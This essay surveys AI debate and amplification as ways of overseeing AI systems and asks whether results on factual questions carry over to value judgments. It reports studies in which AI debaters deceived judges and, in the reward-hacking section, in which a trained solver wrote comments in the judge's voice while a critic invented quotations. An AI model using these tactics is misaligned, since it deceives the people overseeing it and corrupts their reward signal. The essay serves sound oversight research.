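# Do Debate and Amplification Results on Factual Questions Transfer to Value Judgments?

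## How debate and amplification work, and why they are tested on questions with known answers

Debate and amplification are two methods for supervising an AI system on questions too hard for a person to judge alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, AI helpers answer those, and the person combines the answers. Researchers at OpenAI published both proposals in 2018, in response to a problem now known as scalable oversight. Developers commonly train AI models to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, this training rewards answers that look correct, whether or not they are.

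Debate and amplification are intended for a wider range of tasks than experiments have covered. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for AI systems to learn "complex human goals and preferences", and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives as one reason people must check AI outputs that many tasks are subjective or fuzzy. But Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, observed that debate studies had relied on questions with a ground truth, meaning an answer that is fixed independently of the procedure and can be used to score a verdict.

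### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five rules.

1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The instruction to the judge can be as brief as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each agent plays only to win.

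The agents learn by playing many such games against each other, much as Go programs do. After training, the system can stop at the second step and answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which favors Alaska until Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's feeling of certainty doesn't end it, because this judge would already have felt sure of Bali and then of Alaska before hearing Bob's last reply.

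The debate leaves out most of what one could say about Alaska and Bali. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a single debate follows one path through it. If both players are strong, each chooses the arguments that best support its side, so the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game and reading the final score. For the same reason, an agent may not switch positions during the debate. If Alice answered the point about Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would lose for abandoning Alaska.

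The question is about a preference, but every move after the opening concerns a fact about passports. Irving and colleagues assume the judge can already rank pairs of destinations, so the debaters only supply what the judge did not know or had forgotten.

The case for debate depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with whatever the opponent may point to next, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training should lead debaters to it. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. The claim also covers only lies. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it, in which case the opponent has no false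 statement to refute.

The formal argument for debate's power comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they take to solve. Replace the judge with a fast procedure H that reads a question q and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. "Fast" means that its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Alone, the judge can settle whatever H(q) settles. With one adviser who supplies a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes if

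∃x: H(q, x) = 1,

that is, if some x exists that the judge would accept on checking. This covers problems whose solutions are easy to verify even when they are hard to find. Add an opponent who replies with y, and the condition becomes

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

so that x has to survive every possible reply. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question, optimal play settles every problem in the class PSPACE: all those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

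Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many lie in the lower half of that range, which gives her count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of her counts for the two halves is too, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and check whether that number is prime.

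Irving and colleagues present all this as an analogy. The judge in their model has limited time but makes no mistakes, and the agents have unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the result and objects that it leaves out learning, which should be at the centre of any such theory. Value questions raise a more basic problem, because the proof needs the judge's last small verdict to be right, and people agree on what "right" means for primes but may not for values. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal analyses of debate treat the human judgments they use as the definition of what is correct. That makes the mathematics work, but it leaves open whether those judgments should define correctness.

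### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from a person who cannot answer a question but can say which smaller questions would help. Splitting a question this way is called decomposition. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could divide the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact, and keep dividing until the task is to say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

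Training runs in a loop. At first the AI model answers at random, and the person can answer only questions simple enough to need no help. Once the model has learned to imitate those answers, the person can give simple subquestions to copies of it and so answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns to imitate in turn. At each stage the person with several copies does a little better than one copy alone, and the model learns from that difference. In the first experiments a hand-written program took the person's place on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of points. Christiano and colleagues say these tests give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real questions.

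The paper's main example of a real question is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The subquestions include which design is more useful, what each would cost, and what risks each carries, and all of these divide further, down to waiting times and interest rates. A person then has to combine the answers, which according to the paper requires value judgments about how to compare benefits and which risks to accept. There is no external measure of a good answer, so the standard is implicit in how the person combines the parts, and the hope is that the model learns those values along with the competence. In amplification, then, values enter mostly when the answers are recombined, a step that the toy problems reduced to a fixed rule.

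The full case for an answer can be pictured as a tree of small steps, each simple enough for a person to check. Amplification works through the branches and passes the results upwards. In debate, two opponents pick the one branch where they disagree and follow it to the bottom. The two procedures have similar power because both let a person who can check only small steps benefit from a tree far too large to read. In complexity theory, they correspond to two equivalent definitions of PSPACE, debate to the one based on games between opponents and amplification to the one based on nested subproblems.

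Irving and colleagues call the equivalence between debate and amplification approximate. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate the answer comes from an agent with a stake in the outcome. Debate can also be much shallower. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements settle the vacation question, whereas the number of layers amplification needs grows logarithmically with the number of destinations. The two methods also rely on similar assumptions about people. Debate requires that lying be harder than arguing against a lie, and amplification requires that lying be harder than asking the question that would reveal the lie.

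### Four kinds of question

A result about "hard questions" can mean very different things, and four cases need separating.

The simplest case is a factual question with an answer key. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories the judge had not read. The questions came from a dataset where all annotators with unlimited time had agreed on the answer to each question, so the judge's answer could be marked right or wrong.

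A disputed fact also has an answer, but people come to it with strong beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Some judges held the mainstream scientific view of the pandemic and others were sceptical of that view, but experts had labelled every claim true or false by checking it against journal articles.

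Designing the transit system involves both facts and priorities. Construction costs and passenger numbers are facts, if uncertain ones. Two planners with identical forecasts could still choose different designs, because they might disagree about how much a faster commute for many people should count against a lost bus route for a few.

Finally, a value judgment is a verdict about what is good, right or preferable that would remain in dispute even if everyone agreed on all the facts. Carro and colleagues ran debates on moral scenarios, including some in which keeping a promise means breaking the law. Two people can know everything about the promise, the law and the likely consequences, and still disagree about what to do. The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished this kind of disagreement, which he called disagreement in attitude, from disagreement in belief. According to an Oxford University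 Press chapter summary, he held that the methods of science can normally settle disagreements in belief, and that settling them often helps with disagreements in attitude, but that the ethical dispute may remain even when people fully agree on the facts.

Real questions do not divide neatly into facts and value judgments. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) note that values are entangled with many facts, and that a model trained on human judgments of "better" and "worse" will learn both together. Their examples range from "rain falls from clouds" to "rain is good for plants", and it is hard to say exactly where the evaluation begins.

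### Why the tests start with known answers

Irving and Askell also give the clearest account of why experimenters began with factual questions. Debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth. If there were one, developers could train on it directly. But without one, an experimenter cannot tell whether a debate reached the correct answer, because a judge may finish convinced whether the debate exposed their bias or exploited it. Irving and Askell therefore propose starting in simple, verifiable domains, where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, and moving gradually towards value-laden questions.

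They list nine criteria for a good test question. Four matter most here:

- The experimenters know the true answer independently of the debate.
- The false answer is plausible. Otherwise the honest side wins however poor the judge is.
- The debaters know more than the judge, since otherwise one could just ask the judge.
- The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw.

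The hidden-story design of Michael and colleagues satisfies all four. The debaters can read the story but the judge cannot, and this information gap stands in for the gap in ability between a future AI system and its supervisor. Debaters may quote short passages, which the software certifies as genuine, and these quotes are the facts the judge can check.

Accuracy figures also need a baseline for comparison. One baseline is the judge's accuracy without help. The other common one is consultancy, introduced by Michael and colleagues, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The adviser's assigned answer is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of ordinary training on human ratings, with one persuasive expert and nobody to contradict it. Debate could still beat consultancy merely because the judge hears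 both sides, so *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's. Any gain from debate over double consultancy is due to refutation, which is what the central claim is about.

Value judgments fail the first criterion, and it is unclear what would count as a "false answer" under the second. Carro and colleagues accept that their moral scenarios do not meet the usual requirements for such datasets. They could not compute judge accuracy, so they measured persuasion by counting how often the judge sided with each debater.

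The 2018 paper that proposed debate already raised doubts about moral questions. It describes an informal game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice says that a spot is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot, and they keep narrowing the dispute until it is about a single pixel, which she reveals. The honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues note that one can easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and remain sceptical about complex moral questions. They list experiments on value judgment as future work, and they ask whether argument can move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". In that phrase they take for granted that a moral sentiment can be wrong, but nobody has said what would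 show who was wrong in a dispute over a broken promise, as a pixel does in the picture game.

Irving and Askell ask social scientists whether skill at judging debates carries over from one domain to another. They note that expertise often doesn't, but that the ability to evaluate arguments might. They consider such transfer necessary for trusting debate where no independent source of truth exists.

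Suppose a debate procedure makes a judge more accurate on questions with known answers than the same judge is alone or with a consultant. This result transfers, in the sense used here, if the procedure also improves the judge's verdicts on the part of a question that stays open once the facts are agreed. For amplification, transfer means that the gains from splitting up factual problems persist when recombining the parts requires weighing one value against another. If a planner picks a better transit design because a debate corrected the cost estimate, the debate was useful, but this would not count as transfer because only the factual part of the decision improved. "Improve" also needs a meaning that does not depend on an answer key. One candidate is movement towards reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together after full reflection,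 but whether that is the right standard is disputed.

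## What debate studies found on questions with checkable answers

The main human-judge studies of debate from 2022 to 2024 all used the same material, multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. The first results were negative and the later ones clearly positive. Since then, researchers have replaced the human judges with AI models and started using debate to train models. Separate experiments have tested decomposition, the central step in amplification.

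### Short debates that made no difference

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read the stories. Each question had one right and one wrong option. For each option, a writer produced an argument of at most 500 characters and picked one to three snippets of the story to support it. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their option, and a larger one if that option was wrong. The judges were 194 online crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story. They saw the story alone, with snippets, or with both snippets and arguments.

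Judges who saw only the story were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the experimenters had chosen the wrong option. Adding snippets raised their accuracy to 72–74%. When the arguments were added too, accuracy was 68–72%, so the arguments did not help and may have slightly hurt. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

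One possible reason was that neither argument responded to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant, and the slight drop in accuracy disappeared when the payment scheme rewarded judges for abstaining when they were less than 75% sure.

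Both studies compared debate with a demanding baseline, in which judges already had the best snippets and could search the story themselves. A debater could therefore tell them little that they could not find on their own.

### A hidden story and human debaters

Michael and colleagues took the story away from the judge. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judge gave a probability for each answer at the start, revised it every round and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

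S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops immediately at 50–50 scores −1. The logarithm punishes confident mistakes heavily, which gives judges a reason to report what they really believe, and the second term makes long sessions costly.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). In 91% of debates their opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so they knew almost nothing beforehand and learned a lot from both procedures. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. The difference in scores was wider. Human debate averaged −0.89 and human consultancy −1.24, so the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by giving up at the start. Consultancies also ran longer, and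 judges' confidence matched their accuracy less well than in debates.

Another 163 sessions used GPT-4 as the debaters or the consultant. The opponent made no detectable difference in these sessions, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. An opponent is most useful against an adviser who can deceive, and GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

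Michael and colleagues state two limits that matter for value judgments. Their judges started with "no strong opinion on the question", and debate might work differently on "political, ethical, or otherwise ideologically-charged issues". These limits are connected because most people have views about lying or punishment before a debate begins, whereas nobody has a settled view about a character's motives in a story they have never read. Rahman and colleagues and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) have since studied judges' prior beliefs, though on factual questions.

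### Model debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hid the story from judges and used stronger AI debaters. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most convincing one. Debates lasted three rounds. Debaters had 150 words per argument and consultants had 300, so that judges read the same amount either way.

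The experimenters recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges with no help were right 60% of the time, but that figure comes from a separate experiment on 24 different questions, so the 28-point difference between debate and no help is less exact than the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

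Khan and colleagues also tested the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They held a tournament between 20 AI debaters with a model as judge, and rated the debaters as one rates chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the chance that the first wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Each debater got one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. The rating for the right answer was generally higher, and the difference grew as debaters became more persuasive overall, so more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. When a single consultant argued alone, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

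This is good evidence for the claim, at least for questions about stories, but it depends on having an answer key. Researchers can compute a debater's overall rating by counting wins, even in debates about whether to break a promise. But they need to know which side is right to compute separate ratings for arguing the right side and the wrong side. Without separate ratings, a rise in persuasiveness could mean that debates were getting better or that judges were getting easier to fool.

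### What the successful designs have in common

Michael's and Khan's teams ran very similar experiments. In both, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and their quotations from it were verified. One debater always argued for the correct answer, so the judge always had a true case to choose.

Khan and colleagues tested debates in which the debaters could use only quotations, only their own words, or both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with the debaters' own words alone. Adding the debaters' own words to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the side with the wrong answer. An earlier one-turn study by Parrish and colleagues similarly found that snippets helped people and arguments did not. Khan's team limit their result to settings with verified evidence, because without it the dishonest debater could invent a story in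 which the wrong answer is right.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet the consultants' judges did worse, so more evidence alone does not explain the gain from debate. An opponent chooses different passages, including the ones a dishonest consultant would leave out. A claim also becomes more credible when an opponent has a strong incentive to attack it but doesn't.

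*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes double consultancy, in which two advocates argue opposite sides without replying to each other. Comparing this with debate and single consultancy gives a rough estimate of how much of debate's benefit comes from refutation and how much from hearing two sides. On easy questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Debate beat a single consultant by nine points in both cases. Refutation accounts for only 0.3 of those points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones, and the rest comes from having an advocate on each side.

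### Removing the information gap

An information gap is only a stand-in for a gap in ability. A future AI system may be hard to supervise because it reasons better than people do, even when both have read the same documents. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of gap on nine tasks of 128 questions each, with AI models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model in most pairings.

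Debate did better than consultancy throughout. As Kenton's team point out, this is a low bar, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. It is harder to beat a judge who answers without help. When there was a hidden article, debate did beat the unaided judge, except with the weakest of the four judge models. When there was none, the results on text questions were mixed:

- GPT-3.5 improved slightly with debate (p = 0.037).
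- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change (p = 0.1).
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than alone.
- Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse. It was the same model as the debaters, so here there was no difference in ability to bridge.

When there was an article, letting the judge read it worked better than debate. Much of the gain in the hidden-story experiments therefore probably came from recovering some of the information that the experimenters had withheld. That is useful, but a value judgment is by definition still in dispute when everyone has the same facts. In this respect it resembles the tasks without an article, where debate helped little. This comparison is tentative because the judges were 2024 models with no training in judging debates, and Kenton's team suspects that such training would help.

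Kenton and colleagues also tested what happens when the AI system argues for the answer it favors, which is closer to real use. A lone consultant convinced the judge about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against it, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones. So debate may be less likely than consultancy to reinforce a system's existing mistakes, even without a large gain in accuracy.

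### Where the judges went wrong

In consultancies, human judges reached wrong verdicts mostly because they could not get the decisive passage out of a dishonest adviser. This contributed to 52% of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined and 74% of those that Khan and colleagues examined. In debates, the opponent can supply the missing passage, and the most common problem was that the honest debater argued poorly. The honest debater failed to use important evidence in 46% of the wrong verdicts in Michael's debates and chose poor quotations in 67% of those in Khan's. More skilled debaters should make fewer such mistakes, so debate could still improve.

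Other errors look harder to remove. In 29% of the wrong verdicts in Michael's debates, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In 26% of the wrong verdicts in Khan's, the correct answer was hard to prove with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference beyond the text. These cases come closest to a dispute about values, because the judge had to interpret the evidence, not just look for a missing piece of it.

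Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge model got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. The other twelve used questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. In six of those, the judge erred because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

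The sample is small, but it shows why it matters in practice that debate's central claim covers only lies. When debaters disagree about what a question means, both readings may fit the words, so neither debater is necessarily lying.

In an experiment, the answer key settles disputes over what a question means. Michael and colleagues rewarded judges for picking the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so a debate over an unclear question became a debate about what the writer meant. They note that ordinary use has no such writer. The right reading then depends on the person asking, including that person's values and goals, and a debater might persuade the judge to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's interests. Questions about values often raise this problem, because two people can both want a "fair" transit system and mean different things by "fair".

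Experimenters have understandably avoided questions without clearly right and wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues used a large collection of exam questions but left out the business ethics category, which Khan's team had earlier excluded for that reason.

### Debate as a training signal

The Parrish, Michael, Khan and Kenton studies measured how well a judge does after a debate. The original proposal was to train AI systems on the judge's verdicts, and two 2026 papers come closer to testing that.

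Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate produces more accurate verdicts to train on. In their looser form of debate, a proposer model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge saw the whole problem, so there was no information gap. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles that require working out the rule that transforms a grid. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table gives the gain from adding the critic and, for a reviewed set of correct verdicts, how often the judge had checked the solution for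 itself.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked, without → with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
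| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's points without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, the result is more encouraging than Kenton's from 2024, because it shows that debate can help a judge who already has all the information. But the judge needs a way to check objections, such as tracing a program on the input the critic says will break it.

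Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. Kenton's team had also found no significant difference between one round and three, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found none between one turn and two. So far the experiments mostly show the value of a single good objection, whereas in theory debate works through many rounds that narrow a dispute to something the judge can check.

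In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was r, the fraction of votes approving the solution, and the critic's was 1 − r.

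Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, this behavior did not appear and accuracy held steady. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the distance:

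(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

The improvement at the peak is small. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

In early runs with no length limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length, which swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply partly offset this, so extra rounds may matter more in training than in a single test. Kenton's team think that models trained through debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a parallel study by Wells and colleagues, on easier mathematics problems, in which accuracy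 rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

Every task in both 2026 papers had an answer key. Elasky's team could run the programs and compare the grids, and Kenton's team had a reference answer for every problem, which they kept out of debate training and used only to measure the results. Both papers leave harder-to-verify tasks to future work. Kenton and colleagues list "subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed, and warn that a judge may find it much harder there to tell a sound argument from one that only sounds plausible. They could see reward hacking in their own experiment because accuracy fell while reward rose, but on a value question they would have had no accuracy measure to compare with the reward.

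## The case that the gains carry over to value judgments

Debate could work on value questions even without a measure of accuracy, because people may go wrong about values for much the same reasons as about facts. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list among these reasons bias, lack of expert knowledge and limits on how much people can think through. They take the right answer to a value question to be the one a person would give without these limits, and identify this with reflective equilibrium. Debate helped judges with the science-fiction stories by bringing them evidence and objections they would have missed. If the same help moves people towards the answers they would give on full reflection, the gains carry over. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving adds that he expects anyone with a better way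 of making a decision could explain the reasoning to him, so he would not have to take it on faith.

Irving and Askell present the transfer to value judgments as a hope. They hypothesize that the most convincing arguments will lead to "true, useful answers to questions", and say that only experiments can show whether human judges are good enough for this to hold. Debate might also improve judges who drop a bias when someone points it out, but make judges who like hearing their biases confirmed worse. In a 2018 talk, Askell suggested that debate brings out the better side of people above some threshold of "rationality and goodness", and called the idea speculative.

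### Is judging arguments a general skill?

A judge has to check whether a debater's statements are consistent, compare them with known facts, and notice when the debater dodges a question. These skills don't seem to depend on the subject, so someone who notices a dodged question about a character in a story should also notice one about euthanasia.

Irving and Askell compare good judges with "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. They hope to find or train "superjudges" in the same way, since part of the superforecasters' skill came from methods that others could learn. But researchers identified superforecasters by checking their predictions against what happened. They would have to pick superjudges of moral debates by their record on other questions, which works only if skill at judging those questions carries over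 to moral ones.

Some evidence from education suggests that argument skills carry over from one subject to another. Iordanou and Rapanta (2021), in *Argue With Me*, reviewed 29 studies of a teaching method in which students prepare a position, argue it in pairs and reflect on the exchange. Afterwards students used evidence more often, and practice on social topics also improved their arguments about science, and vice versa. However, these students were learning to make arguments, as a debater does. They used evidence mainly to support their own side and attack the other, and less often to deal with evidence against their own view, which a judge most needs to do. According to *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* (2023), researchers agree that argument skills are partly general and partly tied to a subject, but they don't agree on which skills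 are which.

Research on open-minded thinking is closer to what judges do. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reviews 25 years of research that used a questionnaire about people's willingness to consider other opinions and contrary evidence. People who score high evaluate arguments better, even after allowing for differences in cognitive ability. They are also less prone to belief bias, which includes accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is true. For example, someone might accept the argument that roses are alive because every living thing needs water and roses need water. Roses are alive, but this does not follow from the premises.

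High scorers do not, however, show less myside bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favor of what one wants to be true. People with a strong myside bias on one topic do not tend to have it on others, and its strength depends more on the belief than on the person. Stanovich and Toplak suggest that belief bias concerns testable beliefs, such as that health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, while myside bias concerns convictions that facts can influence but not verify, such as that Americans spend too much on health care. Most value judgments are convictions of this second kind.

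Two further studies point the same way. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (2025), myside bias explained a considerable part of the differences in which false claims people believed, but none of 15 measures of individual differences reliably predicted it. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, asked 1,359 Germans to judge 20 factual claims, some about climate and energy and some about migration and security. For each topic they calculated

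b′ = z(R) − z(L),

where R is the share of correct answers on claims where the truth suits the political right, L is the same for the left, and z converts each share to a standard score. A person who is equally accurate on both has a b′ of zero. The direction of people's bias carried over moderately from one topic to the other (r = 0.35), but its strength hardly did (r = 0.10). The index is only moderately reliable, which lowers both correlations. Even so, a judge's fairness on one political topic seems to be a poor guide to their fairness on another.

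The evidence therefore supports a general skill mainly on questions where the judge has no stake, like those in the story experiments. A good record on such questions is only weak evidence that the same person will be fair when their own convictions are involved. Debate might still help that person, because an opponent can raise points the judge would rather skip. Rahman and colleagues found that even judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 did better with debate than with consultancy, although every claim in that study was factual.

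### How much of a moral dispute is factual?

Because values are entangled with facts, a debate that settles the facts may settle much of a moral dispute. Askell points out that an AI system mostly needs to get everyday cases right, not philosophers' dilemmas. In her example, someone choosing between two bicycles cares above all about riding on the local hills, so the fact that one is easier to ride there determines which to buy.

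A public decision is harder. Suppose a city council is considering a supervised injection room, where people can take illegal drugs with a nurse present. Several of the questions are factual:

- How many overdose deaths would the room prevent each year?
- Would more people start using drugs, or fewer seek treatment?
- Would crime increase on the surrounding streets?
- How many lives would the same money save if the city spent it on treatment?

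Debate suits these questions fairly well. If one side predicts more burglaries, the other can quote police records from a city that opened such a room, and the judge can check them.

Now suppose that everyone comes to agree that the room would prevent five deaths a year, leave drug use unchanged and cause the neighbors 20 units of disturbance on some agreed scale. A council member who is willing to trade disturbance against lives will support the room if

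w × d > n,

where d is the number of deaths prevented, n is the disturbance, and w is how much disturbance the member would accept to prevent one death. Debate can correct the estimates of d and n, but w is a value judgment. If members had previously thought that the room would prevent only one death, those with w above 20 would have supported it. At five deaths, everyone with w above 4 does. The correction changes the verdicts of members with w between 4 and 20 and nobody else's. Some members may have no w at all, because they think a city must never help people take illegal drugs, whatever the benefit. Stanovich and Toplak call such commitments protected values, meaning values that people resist trading against others.

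So how much of a moral dispute is factual depends on the members' values of w. If most have a w between 4 and 20, the facts settle nearly everything, and if most are outside that range, the facts settle almost nothing. None of the debate experiments has measured how w is spread among people on a real issue, so the claim that much of moral disagreement is factual is plausible but still a guess.

Values also affect which facts people accept. In the German study, party identification and political values explained about 45% of the variation in b′. Stolp and colleagues kept only claims that people of different political orientations answered differently, so the figure would probably be lower for a random set of facts. This helps the case for debate in one way, since people who disagree about values will often have factual errors to correct as well, but they also have the most reason to defend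 those errors. Each error may also need its own debate, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found no significant carry-over from one factual question to a related one.

Even a debate that corrected every factual error would not change any member's w, so the council's better decision would not count as transfer.

### Showing judges their own bias

Arguments can also bear on w. A debater might point out that the same council member accepted far more noise for a new fire station that would save fewer lives. If the member can't give a reason for treating the two cases differently, they have made a mistake by their own standards, even if nobody knows the right w.

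Irving and Askell propose an experiment based on a similar inconsistency. In an earlier study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving them White-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name significantly affected the chance of a reply, even when the résumés were otherwise identical. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate before the decision. A debater who attacked a candidate because of the name might sound plainly racist, and the opponent could tell the judge to ignore the name and look at the candidate's experience. Researchers could judge the result without knowing which applicants deserve an interview, because most people would agree that the decision should not depend on the name. Debate succeeds if it narrows the gap in reply rates between the two groups. Irving told the Future of Life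 Institute that it fails if the winning debater can subtly use the name to make a candidate look worse.

He also thinks debate has an advantage over amplification here, because the opponent can raise a question that the person deciding might miss. Someone who breaks a hiring decision into subquestions may never think to ask "Am I deciding this because of the name?", and the bias can then affect every step.

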